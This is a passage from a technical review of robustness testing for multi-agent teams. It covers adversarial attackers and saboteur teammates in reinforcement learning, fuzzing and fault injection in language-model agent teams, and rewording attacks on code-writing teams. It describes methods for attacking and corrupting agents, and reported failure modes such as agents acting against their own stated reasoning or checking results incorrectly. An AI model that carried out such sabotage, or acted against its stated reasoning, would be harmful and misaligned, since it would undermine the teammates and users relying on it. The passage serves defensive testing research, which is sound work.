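RARL made teams better at withstanding deliberate attacks but worse in undisturbed battles and under random attacks. A repair can therefore create new failures.

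The last column favours ROMANCE because its own method generated the test attackers, although in separate runs. Under random attacks, ROMANCE leads RAP by less than four percentage points. The two methods also differ in how they store attackers and time their attacks, so the variety of attackers may not explain all of the improvement.

Changing α tests this more directly. On the map with three Stalkers, teams did worse when α was 0 or 0.01, which made the attackers ignore variety completely or almost completely. Larger values all gave similar results.

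ROMANCE teams also coped better than the other teams when they faced more attacks than in training. On a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, Yuan and colleagues trained teams against eight overridden actions per episode. With 14 overridden actions, ROMANCE teams won 41.5% of battles, RAP teams 14.0% and ordinary teams 2.8%.

Later methods vary other parts of the attack. Wolfpack attacks several agents in turn. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which concerns driving, gives attackers different roles, learns which ones should attack together and screens them before they enter training. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) searches for varied strategies for both attackers and defenders. According to the paper, few methods do this because it is hard to keep both sides improving together.

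*AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trained teams of language models against attackers that kept changing, which reduced the attacks' success rate by 12% compared with training on a fixed set. The attackers became more varied as the defenders became more robust. The paper suggests that variety caused the improvement, but the attackers were also refining their attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

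### When an attacker only sabotages

An attacker that controls one teammate throughout an episode can ruin a cooperative task simply by doing nothing useful. The other agents learn nothing from this, because no policy could succeed. ROMANCE limits the problem with its attack budget. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, instead require that an attacker's policy πᵢ be a best response to at least one possible partner:

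πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′.

In the example with two landmarks, an agent that always goes left meets this condition because it would be an ideal partner for one that always goes right, but an agent that always follows its partner to the same landmark does not. The method enforces this condition by training each attacker to cooperate with an extra agent, the manipulator. The manipulator steers the attacker towards strategies that would work with some partner but fail with the tested agent.

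In Overcooked's Cramped Room, this method found a partner that reduced an agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The tested agent relied on the two chefs moving around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. In the same layout, Gessler and colleagues' agents lost almost no score when paired with partners from other training runs, so ordinary cross-play may miss this kind of failure.

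Lauffer and colleagues also tested agents in a game where two players collect coins of matching colours. An agent trained with a copy of itself scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one attack, but only 0.16 against another. An agent trained with one of the new methods scored slightly lower in training, at 0.93, but scored 0.84 and 0.85 against the same two attacks. When the attackers were free to sabotage, adversarial training produced an agent that scored zero even in training.

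Sabotage can also be mistaken for a variety of strategies. One earlier method trained agents to score well with their own partners and badly with others. In Cramped Room they scored 240 and 1.25 respectively, which suggested very different strategies, but with unfamiliar partners the agents were blocking the plate dispenser. With the best-response condition, the agents scored 240 in both cases, so the layout allowed little real variety.

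### Protection against one attack may not help with another

Li and colleagues' finding that robustness to one perturbation often doesn't carry over to others also applies to repaired teams. In their 2026 study, Lee and colleagues tested teams trained against one attack on several others. Their new attack splits the team into two random groups, hides each group from the other and sometimes forces one group to take actions that have as little connection as possible with the other group's. The win rates in a battle with three marines a side were:

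| Training | No attack | FGSM | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Split groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 96.0% | 76.3% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 94.7% | 96.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| ROMANCE | 97.1% | 72.0% | 88.5% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| WALL (Wolfpack) | 97.2% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Split groups | 98.6% | 87.1% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 78.3% |

Training against FGSM raised the win rate under FGSM by 20 percentage points but lowered it under ROMANCE's attackers by almost 17. The drop is less certain because results varied widely between training runs. WALL teams won most battles under Wolfpack but none when the attack split the team.

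Training with split groups helped against every attack in the table, perhaps because the agents had to work while a different set of teammates was out of sight in each episode. But it protected less against FGSM and Wolfpack than training against those attacks directly.

The form of the perturbation also matters. Lee and colleagues trained teams of eight marines, hiding parts of the observations for some teams and altering the same parts with FGSM for others. After one marine was removed, the teams trained with hidden information won 88.4% of battles, compared with 38.5% for the others. A missing teammate is more like missing information than misleading information, so a developer who expects agents to break down should train with hidden observations.

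### A sound retest

The developer should keep each repaired failure as a test and rerun it after every change, which software engineers call regression testing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes this for agents that follow written rules, adding the new failures F to the test set S to form the next set, S ∪ F. These tests can show that an old failure has returned. But once a team has trained on them, passing them no longer shows how the team will handle new situations.

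A successful rerun of an old failure may be luck. Suppose a team fails 30% of the time from each of 1,000 starting states. A tester runs each once and collects about 300 failures. If the tester reruns those 300 without repairing anything, about 210 will succeed, and 70% of the failures will seem to be fixed. But if the tester also reruns the 700 starts that succeeded, about 210 of them will fail, so the total will still be about 300.

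*Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failures in teams of language models. In every system, simply rerunning the task fixed more failures than methods that gave the agents feedback on what had gone wrong. Reruns also turned some successes into failures. A retest therefore has to run both the old team and the repaired one several times from each starting point, to separate the effect of the repair from chance.

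The developer should also keep whole groups of similar failures out of training, such as every collision at one junction, and test whether the repair helps with those too. Holding back random examples isn't enough, because near-copies of them may remain in the training set.

Testing from fresh random starts shows whether the overall failure rate has changed. The original and repaired teams need the same failure threshold, because recalculating a percentile for the repaired team would hide any improvement. Small changes take many episodes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 independent episodes per team.

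Random starts can miss rare failures, so the tester also has to search again. Saved attacks target the old team's weaknesses, and the repaired team may have new ones. The new search should train its attackers against the repaired team, with the same budget as a search against the old one. It should also include kinds of fault that the repair didn't use, because attackers trained from new random seeds may still use the same kind of attack.

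Finally, the developer should repeat the repair with several random seeds, because one retrained team may do well by chance. If the retest leads to another round of training, the developer should add its cases to the regression tests and use new cases for the next retest.

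## Applying these tests to teams of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents usually consists of a few models, often copies of the same one, with different instructions. In a code-writing team, for example, a planner turns the user's request into steps, a coder writes the program and a tester runs it. The agents coordinate by sending each other text. Most such teams never train together, so they lack many of the signals that the methods described so far use.

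Teams of language-model agents usually have no shared reward that adds up over an episode. A program, for example, either passes its tests or doesn't. If a team solves 80% of its tasks and each solved task counts as 1, the mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Gross and colleagues' threshold of two standard deviations below the mean would then be zero, and no run can score below zero. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for these teams, notes that faulty runs often finish without any error signal.

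The agents also have no Q-values of their own, which DisQ, RTCA and Wolfpack need for their calculations. A numerical budget such as ε doesn't work for text either, because adding "not" to a long message is a small change that can reverse an instruction.

Runs are also slow and expensive. In the experiments in *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), one run took 4.5 to 16 minutes and cost $0.17 to $0.20, depending on the team. A thousand runs, one after another, would take 75 to 271 hours. The same request can also produce a different program each time, so a tester may need to run each test several times. At ten runs per test, a thousand runs cover only 100 test cases.

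A tester can still disturb language-model agents, measure which behaviour the tests have covered, search for failures and trace them to a source. Where tests of reinforcement-learning agents relied on numbers, these tests often use another language model to rewrite inputs, read logs and decide whether a run failed, so that model's mistakes become errors in the test.

### Types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classification of failures called MAST, which is unrelated to the testing method MASTest. Six experts read 150 records of runs, and the researchers sorted the problems into 14 failure modes. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs from seven systems. On a sample that experts had also labelled, the model found 77% of the failure modes they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

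The shares of the 14 modes add up to 100%, so they describe how the recorded failures divide up, not how many runs contained each one. Some modes resemble failures of reinforcement-learning teams:

| Failure mode in MAST | Share | Closest counterpart in a reinforcement-learning team |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | TiZero's player running back and forth with the ball |
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | None, because the agents state no reasoning |
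| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% | None if the simulator ends the episode |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% | None, because the team doesn't check its own result |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | A listener that ignores the speaker's messages |

About half of the failures (49.1%) concern stated reasoning, checking the result or deciding when to stop, which are not part of the reinforcement-learning tasks described earlier. In MAST, 32% of failures come under "inter-agent misalignment", but that category includes mismatches between a single agent's reasoning and its actions. Excluding those mismatches leaves 19% that could be coordination failures.

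Because language-model agents write free-form text, they can also fail by giving an answer in the wrong format. A StarCraft agent can't make this mistake because it picks from a fixed list of actions. In *MASLab* (2025), wrong formats accounted for more than half of one team's errors on two of three question sets.

Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, a software-writing team, without changing its model. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. The team's organisation therefore caused some of its failures.

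The shares come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the leading ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps, the most common mode in MAST, appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so they are a poor sign that a run will fail. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

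### How Flare tests a team

Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, developed a testing tool that starts from a team's source code. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the code, the prompts and the rules of AutoGen, the framework used to build the team. It writes a specification of each agent's tasks, the tools it may use, the order in which agents depend on each other and when the run should end.
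2. Another model lists the behaviour to cover. For each agent, this includes its normal tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: repeated empty replies, pointless loops and drifting off the task. For the team, it includes every legal order in which the agents can act.
3. The fuzzer picks a test consisting of a user request, the agents' model settings and their initial order. It may switch one agent to another model or change how random its text is. If the team has no fixed order, it may also rearrange the agents. It leaves the request unchanged, because the specification might not fit a different one.
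4. A model matches the log of the run to the listed behaviour. If the run covered something new, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reuse that test and that kind of change. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.
5. When the time is up, one model compares shortened logs with the specification and reports violations. A second model reviews each report.

The specification serves as the oracle. When people checked its 64 parts for 16 applications, they found 61 correct.

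#### What inter-agent coverage counts

Inter-agent coverage is the share of the legal orders on Flare's list that the tests have run. One of the applications, ShortsMaker, produces short videos. A script writer works first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director who assembles the video. If the order is fixed, there is one legal order and a single run can give 100% coverage. If the voice actor and designer may swap places, there are two, and one run gives 50%.

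The measure does not cover what the agents tell each other. It also leaves out actions taken in an illegal order, although this is one of the failures that Flare is meant to detect. MDPFuzz, by contrast, estimates how similar a run's states are to those already seen and needs no list of correct behaviour.

An application can fail even with full coverage. ShortsMaker's settings prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director could make the video but couldn't then end the run. The agents got stuck in a loop even though Flare had covered the only legal order.

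#### Flare's results

Flare reached an average inter-agent coverage of 96.9% on the 16 applications, compared with 87.4% for the best competing tool. Full coverage on 15 applications and 50% on one would give the same average. Intra-agent coverage, the share of listed behaviours by individual agents that appeared in the tests, was 91.1%, compared with 90.1% for the best competitor. Excluding the three kinds of misbehaviour, Flare's intra-agent coverage was 100%. The score therefore depends partly on how often the agents misbehave, so a well-built application may score lower.

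Flare found 56 previously unknown failures besides five ordinary crashes:

- In 25 cases, an agent did its task wrongly. One had to analyse property listings in Rome but analysed Milan instead.
- In 16 cases, an agent misused a tool or failed to use one.
- In 11 cases, the run ended too early or didn't end properly.
- In four cases, agents acted in the wrong order.

Hui and colleagues call all 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems, but a single agent could also make an error such as confusing Rome with Milan. They traced the failures to 12 causes, and departing from the instructions caused 15 of them.

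The competing tools found only two to six crashes each, but they had no oracle for other failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether Flare's search was better. Running Flare's judges on the competitors' logs would have tested this directly.

The number of failures Flare reports also depends on the model it uses. It reported more team failures with Gemini 3 Pro (67) than with GPT-4.1, although both kinds of coverage were lower with Gemini in the published comparison. Hui and colleagues attribute the extra failures to Gemini's better understanding, but they give no false-alarm rate for either model. *MAESTRO* found that language models can disagree about why a run failed even when they receive the same information.

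### Rewording requests to code-writing teams

Flare keeps the request fixed and changes the team. In *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead kept each team fixed and reworded programming questions without changing their meaning, then checked whether the team could still solve them. One team, PairCoder, wrote correct code for "return n-th Fibonacci number" but failed when asked to "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence".

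A language model made one of four changes at a time. It rephrased a sentence, added one that fitted the description, split one into two or merged two into one. The team then attempted the new question ten times. If every attempt failed, the question counted as a failure. Otherwise, its fitness was

(c − c′)/10 + (1 − average similarity of the plans),

where c and c′ are the numbers of correct programs before and after the change. The second part compares the planner's plans for the two versions. If correct programs fall from nine to six and the plans have an average similarity of 0.8, the fitness is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

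Questions with a fitness above zero stay in the pool for further changes. Since two plans are rarely identical, the second part of the fitness is almost always positive, even when the plans differ only by chance. The search therefore keeps nearly every change that doesn't make the question easier.

Lyu and colleagues tested three teams with three models on four sets of questions. After the search, the teams failed 7.9% to 83.3% of the questions they had originally solved. PairCoder with GPT-4o had the smallest relative drop, from solving 73.8% of one set to 67.9%. MetaGPT had the largest, from 15.2% to 2.4% on competition problems.

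Some of these failures may be due to chance. A question counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of solving a question on each attempt, however it is worded. The team fails all ten attempts at a given version with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%, but if the search tries 15 versions, the chance that it fails all ten on at least one of them is about 35%. With a 50% chance per attempt, this falls to about 1.5%, so the problem mainly affects questions that a team can barely solve.

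#### The gap between planner and coder

Two software developers examined 150 of the failures. In 75.3%, the plan was logically correct but the coder misunderstood it or left something out. In one case, the planner wrote "remove all duplicates", which in that question meant deleting every number that appeared more than once, but the coder kept one copy of each. Faulty plans caused 15.3% of the failures, and in the other 9.3% the rewording had made an ambiguous question mean something else.

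A tester who examined each agent separately might approve the plan and miss the problem, just as they might miss incompatible choices in a reinforcement-learning team. But the experiments covered only teams, so they don't show how often a single model would have misread the same question.

To repair the teams, Lyu and colleagues added a monitor, an agent that explains the plan to the coder and compares the finished code with the plan. Each repaired team also spreads its ten attempts over three wordings of the question. The repaired teams solved 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the team, model and question set.

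This test has the flaw described in the previous section, because it assumes that the old team would have solved none of these questions on a second try. If the old team has a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt, at least one of ten new attempts will succeed about 40% of the time without any repair. If the chance is 20%, this rises to about 89%.

A new search against the repaired teams is better evidence. It found up to 85.7% fewer failures than before the repairs. Part of that improvement may come from the repaired teams rewording questions in the same four ways as the search.

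### Injecting faults into a running team

The tests of MA-Mesh come closest to the earlier perturbations of actions and messages. MA-Mesh is a protective layer in which each agent gets a proxy that can check other agents' work. If an agent stops responding or repeatedly fails these checks, the system replaces it. Lee and colleagues, who are not the group that developed Wolfpack, injected four kinds of fault:

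- Agent chaos stops each agent with a probability of 30%.
- Prompt chaos corrupts the instructions of 20% of agents by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters.
- I/O chaos does the same to what agents send to their teammates.
- Compound chaos applies each of the three with a probability of 20%.

Every run had at least one affected agent. The success rates in writing programs with a graphical interface were:

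| Team | No fault | Agent chaos | Prompt chaos | I/O chaos | Compound chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| C+I, with agents that look for errors | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| EvoMAC, which revises its own organisation | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

The teams' scores differed by only seven percentage points without faults but by 67 when agents stopped. As in reinforcement learning, a good score without faults only weakly predicts performance under serious faults, and robustness to one fault doesn't guarantee robustness to another. C+I, for example, did fairly well with corrupted messages but very badly when agents stopped.

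Replacing agents mattered most. In a web development task under compound chaos, MA-Mesh succeeded in 49.8% of runs. That rate fell to 17.6% without the checks by other agents and to 4.1% without replacement.

Lee and colleagues also report how many of the affected agents each system detected. They don't report how often each system flagged healthy agents, so a system that flagged every agent would get a perfect score. Random characters and missing replies are also easy to notice. In a more realistic test on cloud servers, with overloaded processors, disks and networks, MA-Mesh still solved 56% to 61% of science questions, compared with 34% to 48% for C+I.

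#### Faults that look like normal messages

In practice, messages can lose information and still read normally. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 tests in which messages arrived late, incomplete or not at all. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning, rising to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. MA-Mesh may therefore be worse at detecting such faults than its results with garbled text suggest.

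The experiments also confirm that the same fault does more damage at some moments than at others. In one group of tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a message at different stages. Teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when the lost message carried a tool's result back to the team, but in none when it carried the final evidence to the agent that checks or decides. Teams with a flat structure, where that agent could get the evidence another way, succeeded in at least 94% of runs.

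Across tasks, switching to a flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%. For these faults, how the agents were connected mattered more than which of the three models they used.

### Which parallels rest on experiments

There is good evidence that teammates can absorb errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed and 500 successful debates between models. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but failures to correct an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. A tester therefore has to let the run continue after an error, as in StarCraft.

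Researchers also trace failures by methods similar to those used for reinforcement-learning teams. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Its training examples come from injected faults and from replays with one action changed. Testers have to repeat such replays with language models, because one success may be luck.

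The evidence on shared weaknesses is mixed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, as agents with shared parameters can. Among the failed debates in Pitre and colleagues' study, teams whose agents all used the same model had more trouble correcting errors than mixed-model teams, but fewer communication problems.

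Disagreement between agents is a less certain parallel. Pitre and colleagues trained a model to predict some errors one round ahead, partly from disagreement between the agents' answers. The model is used during a debate, whereas DisQ rejects starting states before a run. Agreement can also be a warning sign, since agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

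Two other parallels are only analogies so far, because none of these studies tested them. A tester could measure something like regret by giving a failed task to a stronger team, or could keep the worst failure for each combination of task and team structure, as MAP-Elites does. The second idea would need a reliable way to tell failures apart, and *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that standard methods for turning text into numbers capture agents' reasoning poorly. Two runs could use similar words but fail for different reasons, or describe the same mistake in different words.
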